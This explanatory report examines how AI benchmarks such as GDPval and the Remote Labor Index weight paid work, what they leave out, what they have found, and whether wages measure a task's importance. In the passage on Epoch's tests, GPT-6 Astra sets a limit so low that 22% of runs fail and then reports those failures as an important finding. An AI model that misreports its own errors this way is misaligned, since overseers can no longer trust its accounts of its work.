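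Before ranking the occupations, the researchers dropped every category called "All Other", which cut the list from 831 occupations to 761. These categories hold jobs that have no category of their own. According to the paper's appendix, one of them, "Computer Occupations, All Other", includes penetration testers, who break into computer networks with the owner's permission to find weak points.

Information security analysts, who mostly defend networks, have their own category. Singulariki, a website that compiles official data, lists 179,430 jobs and median pay of $124,910 for them in *Information Security Analysts vs Penetration Testers*. The same page lists 439,380 jobs for penetration testers, which looks like the figure for the entire catch-all category. O\*NET's *Penetration Testers* also gives the catch-all's pay and headcount, with no separate figures for penetration testers. Nobody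 can use these statistics to calculate a market weight for penetration testing, the civilian job closest to offensive hacking. The job is similar enough to military work that My Next Move's *Penetration Testers*, a careers page built on O\*NET, matches it with military titles such as "Basic Offensive Cyber Operator" and "Cyber Warfare Technician".

The omission looks like a side effect of classification rather than a decision to avoid offensive security work. O\*NET's *Occupational Listings* also puts information security engineers, who install firewalls and other protections, under the same catch-all. Dropping the catch-all may not have changed which occupations GDPval tested. Its total wage bill is roughly $50 billion, while the fifth place in professional and technical services, where it most likely belongs, went to an occupation with $109 billion. The security analysts, whose wage bill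 is about $22 billion, are not in the test either.

Some of GDPval's experts used to work for employers such as the Department of Defense, the Air Force, Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. But they wrote tasks for the 44 civilian occupations, and the paper doesn't describe what these experts contributed. Someone who left the Air Force may well have written a task about buying supplies or managing a project.

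### What weight would the armed forces get?

Other official figures allow an estimate of the missing weight. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wage and salary accruals* (2025) puts US military wages and salaries at $139.0 billion in 2024. DBnomics' *Table 2.2B. Wages and Salaries by Industry* (2025), which republishes the bureau's data, puts all US wages and salaries that year at $12.39 trillion, so the military's share was 1.1%.

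Another way is to add military pay to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wage bill, which is smaller because it leaves people out. Military pay averaged $97,065 per full-time equivalent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wage and salary accruals per full-time equivalent employee* (2025). That implies about 1.43 million full-time posts.

| Method | Armed forces | Total, including armed forces | Share |
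|---|---|---|---|
| All wages and salaries, 2024 | $139 billion | $12.39 trillion | 1.1% |
| Employer survey (May 2025) plus military pay (2024) | $139 billion | $10.99 trillion | 1.3% |
| Headcount | 1.43 million | 156.9 million | 0.9% |

Military personnel cost $213 billion with benefits included, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Compensation of employees* (2025). That equals only 1.7% of all wages and salaries, even when nobody else's benefits are counted.

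Measured by pay, the entire US armed forces would therefore have about the same market weight as the country's lawyers. Military work includes a large group of strategic tasks, and its weight is no higher than the 2% given to strategic tasks in the invented example of systems A and B. A system could fail at all military work and still score nearly 99%. Fighting and command weigh even less, because military pay also covers cooks, mechanics and clerks.

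Under GDPval's own rules, the armed forces would rank first in the government sector by a wide margin if counted as a single occupation, since compliance officers, who now lead it, earn $34 billion in total. Military pay is already part of the 11.3% of GDP that qualified government as a sector. Soldiers are left out because the employer survey and O\*NET don't cover them, and many of their jobs would probably fail the digital test anyway. If included, they would replace recreation workers, who now rank last of the sector's five occupations. The total would stay at 44 occupations, so the armed forces would get 2.3% of the score, about twice their share of pay.

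### Weights from freelance prices

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects and doesn't use wage statistics. The researchers used the categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, because they found O\*NET's less suited to this kind of work. They removed the categories that were hard to test, leaving 43 of Upwork's 64, and the final 240 projects cover 23.

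The RLI's projects are real past work, mostly from Upwork freelancers, who supplied the client's brief, the files, the finished product, the hours and the price. The average price is $633 and the median is $200. Freelancers are mostly self-employed, so the RLI draws on people the official wage survey excludes.

It also reports two scores that GDPval does not separate. The automation rate is the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, and every project counts the same. "Dollars earned" adds up the prices of the projects the AI completes, out of a possible $143,991. A project that cost $10,000 makes up about 0.4% of the first measure and 7% of the second. An agent that completes only cheap projects will look much worse on dollars earned than on automation rate.

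The RLI shares some of GDPval's exclusions. It has no physical work, no projects that require dealing with people, and no deliverables in proprietary formats that evaluators could not open. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. That would exclude most work in politics and strategy, even if it were sold on Upwork.

The researchers posted a job advertisement for each eligible category and kept the projects that passed their checks. The number of projects in a category therefore depends partly on who replied, so the mix of projects also does not show what the market buys. The researchers did find that their projects took the same time, on average, as a random sample of Upwork jobs.

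### Weights from what people use AI for

Another approach is to weight tasks by how often people already ask AI systems to do them. The best-known source of such data is the Anthropic Economic Index, published by the company that makes Claude. Handa and colleagues did the underlying research, which Patwardhan and colleagues describe as an analysis of millions of real conversations to see which occupational tasks people hand over to Claude. If 30% of conversations were about programming, programming would get a weight of 0.3, however many programmers there are and whatever they earn.

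Usage data include unpaid work, such as planning a child's birthday party, which payroll records miss. But they are a poor basis for defining general AI, because people soon stop asking for things a system does badly. A test weighted by use would therefore give almost no weight to the system's weaknesses. Usage data also lag behind capability, as growth figures do. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that technologies such as electricity and computers can take decades to spread through the economy.

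Usage studies can correct for part of this by comparing use with the work people do. *Working with AI* (2025) groups O\*NET's roughly 19,000 tasks into 332 activities that different occupations share. It combines employment figures with O\*NET's task ratings to estimate how often American workers perform each activity. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matches tasks in 748 occupations with "skills", sets of instructions that people write for AI agents and publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. The people who publish skills are mostly technically sophisticated early adopters, so the data reflect their interests more than those of the workforce.

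Both studies use O\*NET to classify what they find, so they have the same gaps. If an officer asked an AI agent to help draft a battle plan, O\*NET would have no rated military task to match the request. A study like these would have to classify it as a civilian task or discard it.

### How well AI tests match the labour market

GDPval and the RLI are unusual in trying to represent paid work at all. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 tests of AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, to all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET. A language model matched a sample of the tasks to fields of work and skills, and people who checked 90 of the matches agreed with about nine in ten.

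Computing and mathematics tasks dominate the tests, although by the study's count this field accounts for 7.6% of American employment. Management is 88% digital and very well paid but gets 1.4% of the test tasks, and law is 70% digital but gets 0.3%. The tests focus mostly on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and largely omit dealing with other people, which matters in most jobs. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains this better than economic value does, since test developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and mark.

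Of the 43 tests, GDPval covers the most skills (59%) and ties with one other for the most broad fields of work (48%). The RLI covers only 17% of the skills and 22% of the fields, but Wang and colleagues could analyze just nine of its projects, because its developers keep most of them private to stop AI companies from training on them. Together, the 43 tests cover 13 of the 23 fields (57%).

Some researchers narrow the range further. *Future of Work with AI Agents* keeps only tasks that people do on a computer and more than once a month, in occupations that mainly use computers. That leaves 2,131 of the 18,796 tasks. The monthly rule suits a study of everyday office work, but it also removes rare tasks, however important, such as a finance ministry's response to a currency crisis.

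Wang and colleagues take their employment and pay figures from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, which has none for soldiers. Their comparison can therefore show that AI tests neglect managers and lawyers, but not whether the tests neglect soldiers.

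## What have tests built from paid work found?

GDPval and the RLI give very different results on how much paid work AI can do. Both tests compare an AI system's work with a paid professional's, but the highest GDPval score is about 80%, while the highest RLI score is about 16%.

### GDPval's scores

OpenAI published its first GDPval results in September 2025, after testing seven models on the 220 open tasks. Each comparison took the expert graders more than an hour on average. The comparisons were blind, but Patwardhan and colleagues mention that Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok, so the graders may sometimes have guessed whose work they were judging.

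Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first. The graders judged 47.6% of its work to be at least as good as the professional's. A model as good as the professionals would score at least 50%, since it would win as often as it lost and ties count as successes. Claude was therefore close to the professionals' standard on these tasks, though it lost more than half of the comparisons. It was particularly good at layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was more accurate.

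Scores have risen a lot since then. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard* gives 79.9% as the highest score on the same 220 tasks, a rise of 32 points. That rise is only a rough measure of progress, because Mercor, a company that builds AI tests with professionals, ran the test itself and may have graded differently from OpenAI.

Performance varied considerably around the averages. In the original results, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rate fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale, but every model did badly in some other sectors. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when the researchers prompted it to check its files carefully before submitting them.

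In another experiment, the researchers cut the task descriptions to 42% of their original length on average by leaving out details such as where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the task and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. Vague requests are common at work. The experiment used an earlier version of the open set, so its scores can't be compared directly with the main results.

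### What checking does to the savings

A model that does a task in minutes saves an expert much less time than its speed suggests, because somebody has to check the result. Suppose an expert gives a task to a model, reviews what comes back and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the expected time as

E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time the expert takes to review its work, and H is the time the expert would take to do the task alone. The model's win rate, w, serves as the probability that its work is good enough.

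For GPT-5, H was 404 minutes, R was 109 minutes and w was 0.39. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the expert, which makes M about 4.5 minutes. So

E[T] = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert saves only 44 minutes, so the 90-fold advantage shrinks to about 1.12-fold. The paper's figures for four OpenAI models show that raw speed is a poor guide to the time saved:

| Model | Win rate | Speed advantage without review | Speed advantage with review and repair |
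|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four, but using it made the expert slower. Using a model saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% with GPT-5's figures. If w rose to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the expert would work about 2.1 times as fast. If someone still spent 109 minutes checking each piece of work, even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times as fast.

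Making the model faster hardly helps. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. But using fewer turns mostly reduces M, which was already only about 1% of the total for GPT-5.

The formula is probably too harsh on the models, because it leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work and assumes that the expert throws away everything the model got right. On the other hand, it also leaves out the damage a very bad mistake can do.

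To see how bad the failures were, the researchers asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to the human's. About 3% of their ratings were "catastrophic", a category that includes a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, about 26% were "bad", and just under half were "acceptable but subpar". In the remaining 23%, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

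If 3% of GPT-5's failures are catastrophic, then it fails catastrophically on nearly 2% of all the tasks it attempts. By the paper's estimates, the expert saves about $55 per task by trying GPT-5 first. If the reviewer missed every catastrophic mistake, an average loss of about $3,000 per mistake would cancel that saving. A loss of $3,000 is small for a wrong diagnosis, though a good reviewer would catch many of these errors.

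If the pass mark were lowered to include all the work that the second experts found acceptable, GPT-5's success rate on the same ratings would rise from 39% to about 82%.

### Freelance projects

Three judges assess each RLI project, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as the job they had paid for. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also checked every AI project marked as a success, which is a better safeguard than the agreement rate.

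In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned $1,720, only 1.2% of the money available, so the projects it completed were mostly cheap ones. Across about 400 evaluations, 46% of the AI agents' work was of poor quality, 36% was incomplete or had missing parts, and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

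By July 2026, the top automation rate had risen more than sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for its Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Some of this rise probably came from a better test set-up. The agents now had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised their work until they had fixed it. The spending limit also rose, from $30 per project originally to $150 for Fable 5. Humans had done half of the projects for $200 or less, so an AI that spent $150 to complete a project would not always save the client much money.

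Some coverage gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had tested the model on only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. The later figure of 15.8% matches 38 out of 240, so the evaluators presumably finished the rest afterwards. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also gave 15.8% in late July 2026, with Fable 5 in first place.

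Those results predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer models would probably do better. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional software one of the agents' weakest skills, and models have since improved at using computers. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

On GDPval, success fell as tasks got longer, but on the RLI the pass rate stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the human professional had needed. Models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they failed at some things a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game. The Center for AI Safety concluded that METR's measure, which is based on task length, doesn't work for this mix of projects. Length may be a better guide to difficulty on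 GDPval because its tasks mostly produce office documents. On the RLI, the kind of work seems to matter much more.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent. It adjusted the agent until its pass rate on four earlier systems matched the human judges' 3.3%, then applied it to two newer models. The agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human judges did.

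One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A judge can notice the model's flaws only by opening the 3D file in the right program and examining it, and AI judges are bad at this for the same reason AI workers are.

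### Longer professional work

Results from newer tests of professional work disagree just as much. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests AI agents on long professional-services tasks that require several applications. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* ranks Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, ahead of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 (75.5%) and Opus 5.5 (73.5%).

The same Gemini model also leads Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks written by attorneys, but scores only 27.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Law is a professional service too, and Harvey LAB grades finished work such as memos and marked-up contracts. Depending on which of the two scores they saw, readers might think that AI had nearly mastered professional services or that it was years away from being useful.

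Epoch AI tested AI on its own employees' work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on the scoring sheets. But Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a human employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. In general, the AI systems did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement.

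Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and Epoch had begun to automate it. This is sensible for a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but the score then understates how well AI does the job as a whole, because it leaves out work that AI has already taken over.

Better models have not changed the overall result. On 17 November 2026, Epoch AI published results for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

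### Why the scores differ so much

GDPval and the RLI test different mixes of work, which probably explains much of the gap between their results. GDPval has many written reports, spreadsheets and presentations, while the RLI has much more 3D design, architecture, video and audio, which current models do less well. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration.

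This effect can be large. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of document tasks and 10% of design tasks. On a test with nine document tasks for every design task, it would score 73%. If the proportions were reversed, it would score 17%.

The clarity of the instructions does less to explain this gap, because RLI projects also come with a written brief and all the necessary files. It matters more for the difference between tests and jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the RLI and APEX-Agents. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but think the tasks are too self-contained for even very high scores to mean that AI could take over whole professions. Epoch's tasks are closer to a real job in this respect, because the models had to gather much of the context themselves.

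The same work can get different scores depending on the pass mark. Epoch's 65% is the average share of requirements met, but no task was done to an employee's standard. This gap can easily arise when a task has many requirements. If a report has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average score is 95%, but it meets all 20 in only 36% of reports. A client may forgive a small formatting error, but an accountant can't submit a tax return with a wrong total.

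GDPval and the RLI may set different pass marks in practice, even though both use a professional's work as the standard. A GDPval grader chooses between two documents, while an RLI judge also has to imagine whether a client would pay for the work. Professionals also vary in quality, so a model can beat a careless one with work that a good one would consider unacceptable.

Experts often disagree about which piece of work is better. On GDPval, two human graders agreed 71% of the time, while OpenAI's automated grader agreed with humans 66% of the time. Experience with the RLI suggests that this five-point gap could grow as models get better at producing work that looks right. An automated grader can rank models well enough and still give a badly wrong estimate of how much of the work they can do.

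### Comparing the scores with the economy

None of these results shows that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Even perfect scores on both GDPval and the RLI would not show this, because the two tests don't cover most paid work.

The results support the narrower claim that the best models can match professionals on a large share of clearly specified assignments that end in a document or a spreadsheet. The evidence that AI can do paid work autonomously, as OpenAI's charter requires of AGI, is much weaker. Fable 5 failed about five out of six RLI projects, and none of the models Epoch tested in November 2026 could do its employees' work to the usual standard.

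If AI had already taken over a large share of paid work, employment statistics should show it. So far, the clearest changes are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After allowing for events that affected whole firms, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations stayed stable.

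The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends this work to April 2026 and gives average yearly growth since ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | −3.8% | +2.0% |

The fall among young workers is large, but they made up only 7.4% of the sample at the start. Overall employment in the most exposed occupations is still growing, which would be surprising if AI had replaced most of the people in them.

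Economists also disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a Danish study that found similar age patterns but no link to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had tried to rule this out by excluding jobs that people can do remotely, and their result held.

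Economic output shows even less sign of a takeover. The Stanford researchers found no break in the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Of their 12 indicators of an AI-driven transformation, seven showed no evidence, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two, the share of income going to owners of capital, was already rising long before ChatGPT.

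The most direct comparison for the RLI comes from Upwork, the source of most of its projects. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who studied 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while their hourly rates became more useful.

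That 7% is not an automation rate, because clients may have stopped hiring for some jobs and started hiring for others, and demand can change for reasons unrelated to AI. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for similar work, but hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Hourly contracts for AI-related work involved about 41% more hours, which suggests that clients were mostly buying more work rather than paying higher rates.

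Employment can also hold up for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that customers may prefer to deal with a person and institutions may need a human to take responsibility. If AI makes a service cheaper, people may also buy so much more of it that the industry hires more workers, even though each customer takes less of a worker's time.

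## Does a market price show how much a task matters?

Under market weights, a task counts for more when people earn more by doing it. But a wage shows roughly what one more worker is worth to an employer, which can be far less than the value of having the work done at all.

Suppose a hospital employs ten cleaners. The first keeps the operating theatres fit for use, and without any cleaning the hospital would have to close. The tenth mops the corridors a second time each day. If plenty of people will do the job for $18 an hour, the hospital keeps hiring until another cleaner would add less than $18 an hour of benefit. It pays all ten the same wage, so its cleaning bill is $180 an hour, although it would pay many times that to avoid closing.

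A hospital cleaner's wage can also change when the importance of the work doesn't. It rises if fewer people are willing to clean or if the cleaners' union bargains well, and it falls if the hospital is the only large employer in town. Licensing rules limit how many people may practise as doctors, which raises doctors' pay whether or not the rules improve treatment.

Adam Smith used water and diamonds in 1776 to show that a thing's price can differ greatly from its usefulness. Nobody can live without water, yet it costs almost nothing, while diamonds are expensive and hardly anyone needs one. Economists later explained this by separating total value from marginal value, the value of one more unit. Water is so plentiful that another litre adds little, while diamonds are scarce enough that another one is still worth a lot. A weight based on a wage bill is the value of the last worker multiplied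 by the number of workers, so it can badly understate work that is essential but easy to hire for.

### Small changes and large ones

For small changes, spending is the right basis for weights. The economist Charles Hulten proved this in 1978, and his theorem can be written as

ΔY/Y ≈ (Sᵢ/Y) × (ΔAᵢ/Aᵢ)

Here Y is GDP, Sᵢ is the sales of industry i, and Aᵢ is its productivity, meaning how much it makes from given inputs. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for a fifth of all spending. If its productivity falls by 10%, total output falls by 2%. The effect depends on sales because an industry that becomes 1% more productive can make the same goods with 1% fewer inputs, which frees resources worth about 1% of its sales for use elsewhere.

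The theorem holds only if prices reflect marginal values and the economy has had time to adjust. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) points out that disruptions during Covid-19 and recent wars caused losses much larger than the GDP share of the sectors they hit first.

Large changes cause trouble even after everyone has adjusted, if tasks are complements. This means that more of one task is of little use without more of the others. Economists call such tasks weak links, or O-rings, after the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A simple weak-link production function for ten tasks is

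Y = 10 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀)

Here xᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done. If every x is 1, output is 1 and each task earns 10% of all income. The next table shows what happens when the amount of one task changes and the other nine stay at 1.

| Amount of the task done | Change in output expected from its 10% share | Actual change in output | Its share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
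| 0.1 | −9% | −47% | 53% |
| 0.5 | −5% | −9% | 18% |
| 1.01 | +0.1% | +0.1% | 9.9% |
| 2 | +10% | +5% | 5% |
| 10 | +90% | +10% | 1% |
| No limit | No limit | +11% | 0% |

The 10% share is accurate for a 1% improvement, but it greatly overstates the benefit of a huge improvement and understates the damage from a collapse. No amount of extra work on the task can raise output by more than about 11%, while output nearly halves if nine-tenths of the task goes undone.

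This asymmetry makes market weights a better guide to what AI could add to an economy than to how much harm it could do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damaging one link can cause very large losses. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article. If software had a 2% share in the formula above, an unlimited supply would raise output by 2%, while losing nine-tenths of it would cut output by 15%.

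The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs are complements when it is below one, and in the formula above it is 0.5. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) estimates that inputs are complements in 86.2% of US industries, with an average elasticity of 0.49. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) review estimates of how easily capital replaces labour and use an elasticity of 0.3 for tasks.

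These differences have large effects. Conversable Economist reports an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. A weak-link formula gives 19% if the elasticity is 0.2 and the people AI replaces do no other work. If the elasticity were 0.5 instead, GDP would double.

The gain is larger still if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) assumes that they can. Under its formula, with an elasticity of 0.5, making 90% of tasks almost free would raise output a hundredfold. That is hard to believe, because an economy also needs land, machines and people with particular training, but it shows how much the gain depends on where workers go next. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between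 economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to their different views of such bottlenecks.

### What nobody pays for

People benefit from a public good, such as an early warning of an epidemic, whether or not they pay for it, so private buyers pay too little. Governments fill part of the gap, but a disease monitor's salary reflects what it costs to hire one, not the number of deaths the monitor prevents. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by Coyle and Poquiz on a similar problem with GDP, which misses much of the value of free digital services.

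Prices also leave out harms to other people. Jones points out that AI labs do not bear the full cost of the risks they impose on everyone else, and he estimates what people would pay to avoid those risks. American policy analysts commonly value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is spread over two decades, this would justify spending about 5% of GDP every year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation leaves out whether the spending would reduce the risk. Even so, the market weight of AI safety work depends on what labs and funders choose to spend, which could be a small fraction of what the public would pay.

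Contests can push prices in the other direction. Suppose two companies are fighting over a patent worth $10 million, and a better lawyer would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. That lawyer is worth up to $1 million to the client, but the opponent expects to lose the same amount. If the opponent then hires an equally good lawyer, the odds return to 50% and each company is poorer by its lawyer's fee, though GDP includes both fees.

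High pay therefore overstates how much such work benefits society as a whole. The work does matter for power, because it can decide who wins, but its price is a poor measure of that too. A soldier's pay depends on what other jobs offer, while the value of a slightly better army depends on how strong the enemy is and what the war is about.

Law and custom keep other tasks off the market. Most countries forbid selling votes, and a judge earns the same salary whether a case concerns a garden fence or a national election. A country can pay conscripts less than volunteers would demand, which lowers the wage bill for the same army. People who guard a party leader out of loyalty may earn nothing. Changing the law or the custom would change the market weights of these tasks without changing how much they matter.

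### The moving basket

Market weights also change in response to AI, as in the invented economy where office support and bookkeeping became cheap once AI could do them. The same thing has happened to computers. Their share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, but Jones and Tonetti show that it has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. Someone who looked only at income share might conclude that computers matter less than they did in 2000.

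The problem is worst when AI is close to doing everything. Suppose AI can do an unlimited amount of nine of the ten tasks in the weak-link formula. Output grows tenfold, and all income goes to whoever does the tenth task. The AI can do 90% of valuable work under the original weights but none under current weights.

An occupation can gain weight in a wage-based test as AI takes over parts of it. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more, because the job involves more than reading scans. He thinks automating 75% of the tasks in a job can raise its pay. A test that weights whole occupations by their current wage bills would give radiology more weight, even though much of the original work had become easy for AI.

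If AI could eventually do all paid work, wages might be a very poor measure of how much a task matters. Restrepo (2025) models such an economy in *We Won't be Missed* and finds that wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. Two jobs that took the same amount of computing would then pay the same, even if one mattered far more to everyone else.

Fixing the weights at an earlier date prevents such shifts, but the basket of tasks becomes outdated. Weights from 1950 would still give a share to elevator operators and typists, and nothing to people who repair computers. Jones and Tonetti avoid this in their model by defining tasks very broadly, so that a tractor is just a new way to till the soil. A tester could do the same, but "till the soil" is too vague to grade. Publishing one score with fixed weights and another with current weights would at least show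 how much of a change in the score came from prices.

### The case for using prices

Despite these problems, prices contain information that would be very hard to collect in any other way. Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that knowledge about what people want and can do is scattered among millions of them, and market prices bring some of it together. A nurse's wage, for example, depends on the choices of patients, insurers, hospitals and people who considered nursing but did something else.

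Agrawal and colleagues describe a challenge to Hayek by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, who argue that AI could process so much information that centralized decisions would become more efficient than markets. Even if that is right, today's test developers have no such AI planner to consult. Their realistic alternative to prices is a panel of experts, who would have their own blind spots.

Wages are also hard for a developer to rig. OpenAI can't raise accountants' pay to make its models look better, whereas a developer that decided for itself how much each task counts could favour the tasks its models did well. OpenAI can still choose which occupations to test, as it did when it limited GDPval to mostly digital ones.

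Wage bills are a close to ideal measure of how many people's incomes are at risk. A bookkeeper who loses a $50,000 job and finds another at $38,000 is $12,000 a year worse off, however much bookkeeping matters to civilisation. The difference between marginal and total value, a serious problem when wage bills are used for other purposes, doesn't matter here. If AI improves each kind of work only slightly, spending is also a good basis for estimating the effect on GDP, by Hulten's theorem.

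### Coordination between agents

Using prices to predict displacement still requires a way to tell when AI will replace people, and scores on individual tasks may not be enough. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* that economic transformation depends on how well AI agents work together as well as on their individual skills. Shane Legg, a founder of Google DeepMind, also proposed universal intelligence with Hutter, a measure that scores a single agent. Imas now calls the single agent "the wrong economic object" because organisations do most of the competing in an economy.

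The accompanying paper, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), illustrates the argument with a small invented economy. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers have the reverse scores. Two coordinators score 1 at both but are good at helping others work together. A team's basic productivity is the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing scores, a two-task version of the weak-link formula. A coder alone gets 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while a balanced team of coders and writers gets 5.

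In an economy of only coders, each earns 1.49. When the writers arrive, a coder's pay rises to 4.13, although the coder is no better at coding. The coordinators come last on both tasks and would earn 0.70 working alone, but they earn 2.41 in a team. Their pay depends on who else is on the team, so no test of individual workers could predict it.

Coordination also determines how large a firm should be. In the model, output per worker is highest at a size of

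m* = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

where c is the average coordination score of the firm's members. With c at 0.75, the coders' and writers' score, the best size is six. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Once c passes 1, a larger firm always produces more per worker. Greater skill at coding or writing raises output at every size but does not change the best size.

Imas and colleagues then add AI agents that firms can copy without limit, at a fixed cost per copy. If the AI only matches the average person's solo skill and coordination, all 14 people keep their jobs, but the extra output lowers prices. Coders' and writers' pay falls from 4.15 to 2.90, and coordinators' pay from 2.41 to 1.30. The market weight of their work shrinks even though they keep doing it. This is why Imas expects the effects of AI to appear in wages before employment.

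If the AI becomes better than every human at both tasks but no better at coordination, AI firms still have only about seven members. The coordinators now earn more than the coders and writers (0.48 versus 0.39) because they can make very capable AI agents more productive. If coordination improves past the threshold instead, one giant AI firm supplies the large market and some coordinators lose their jobs.

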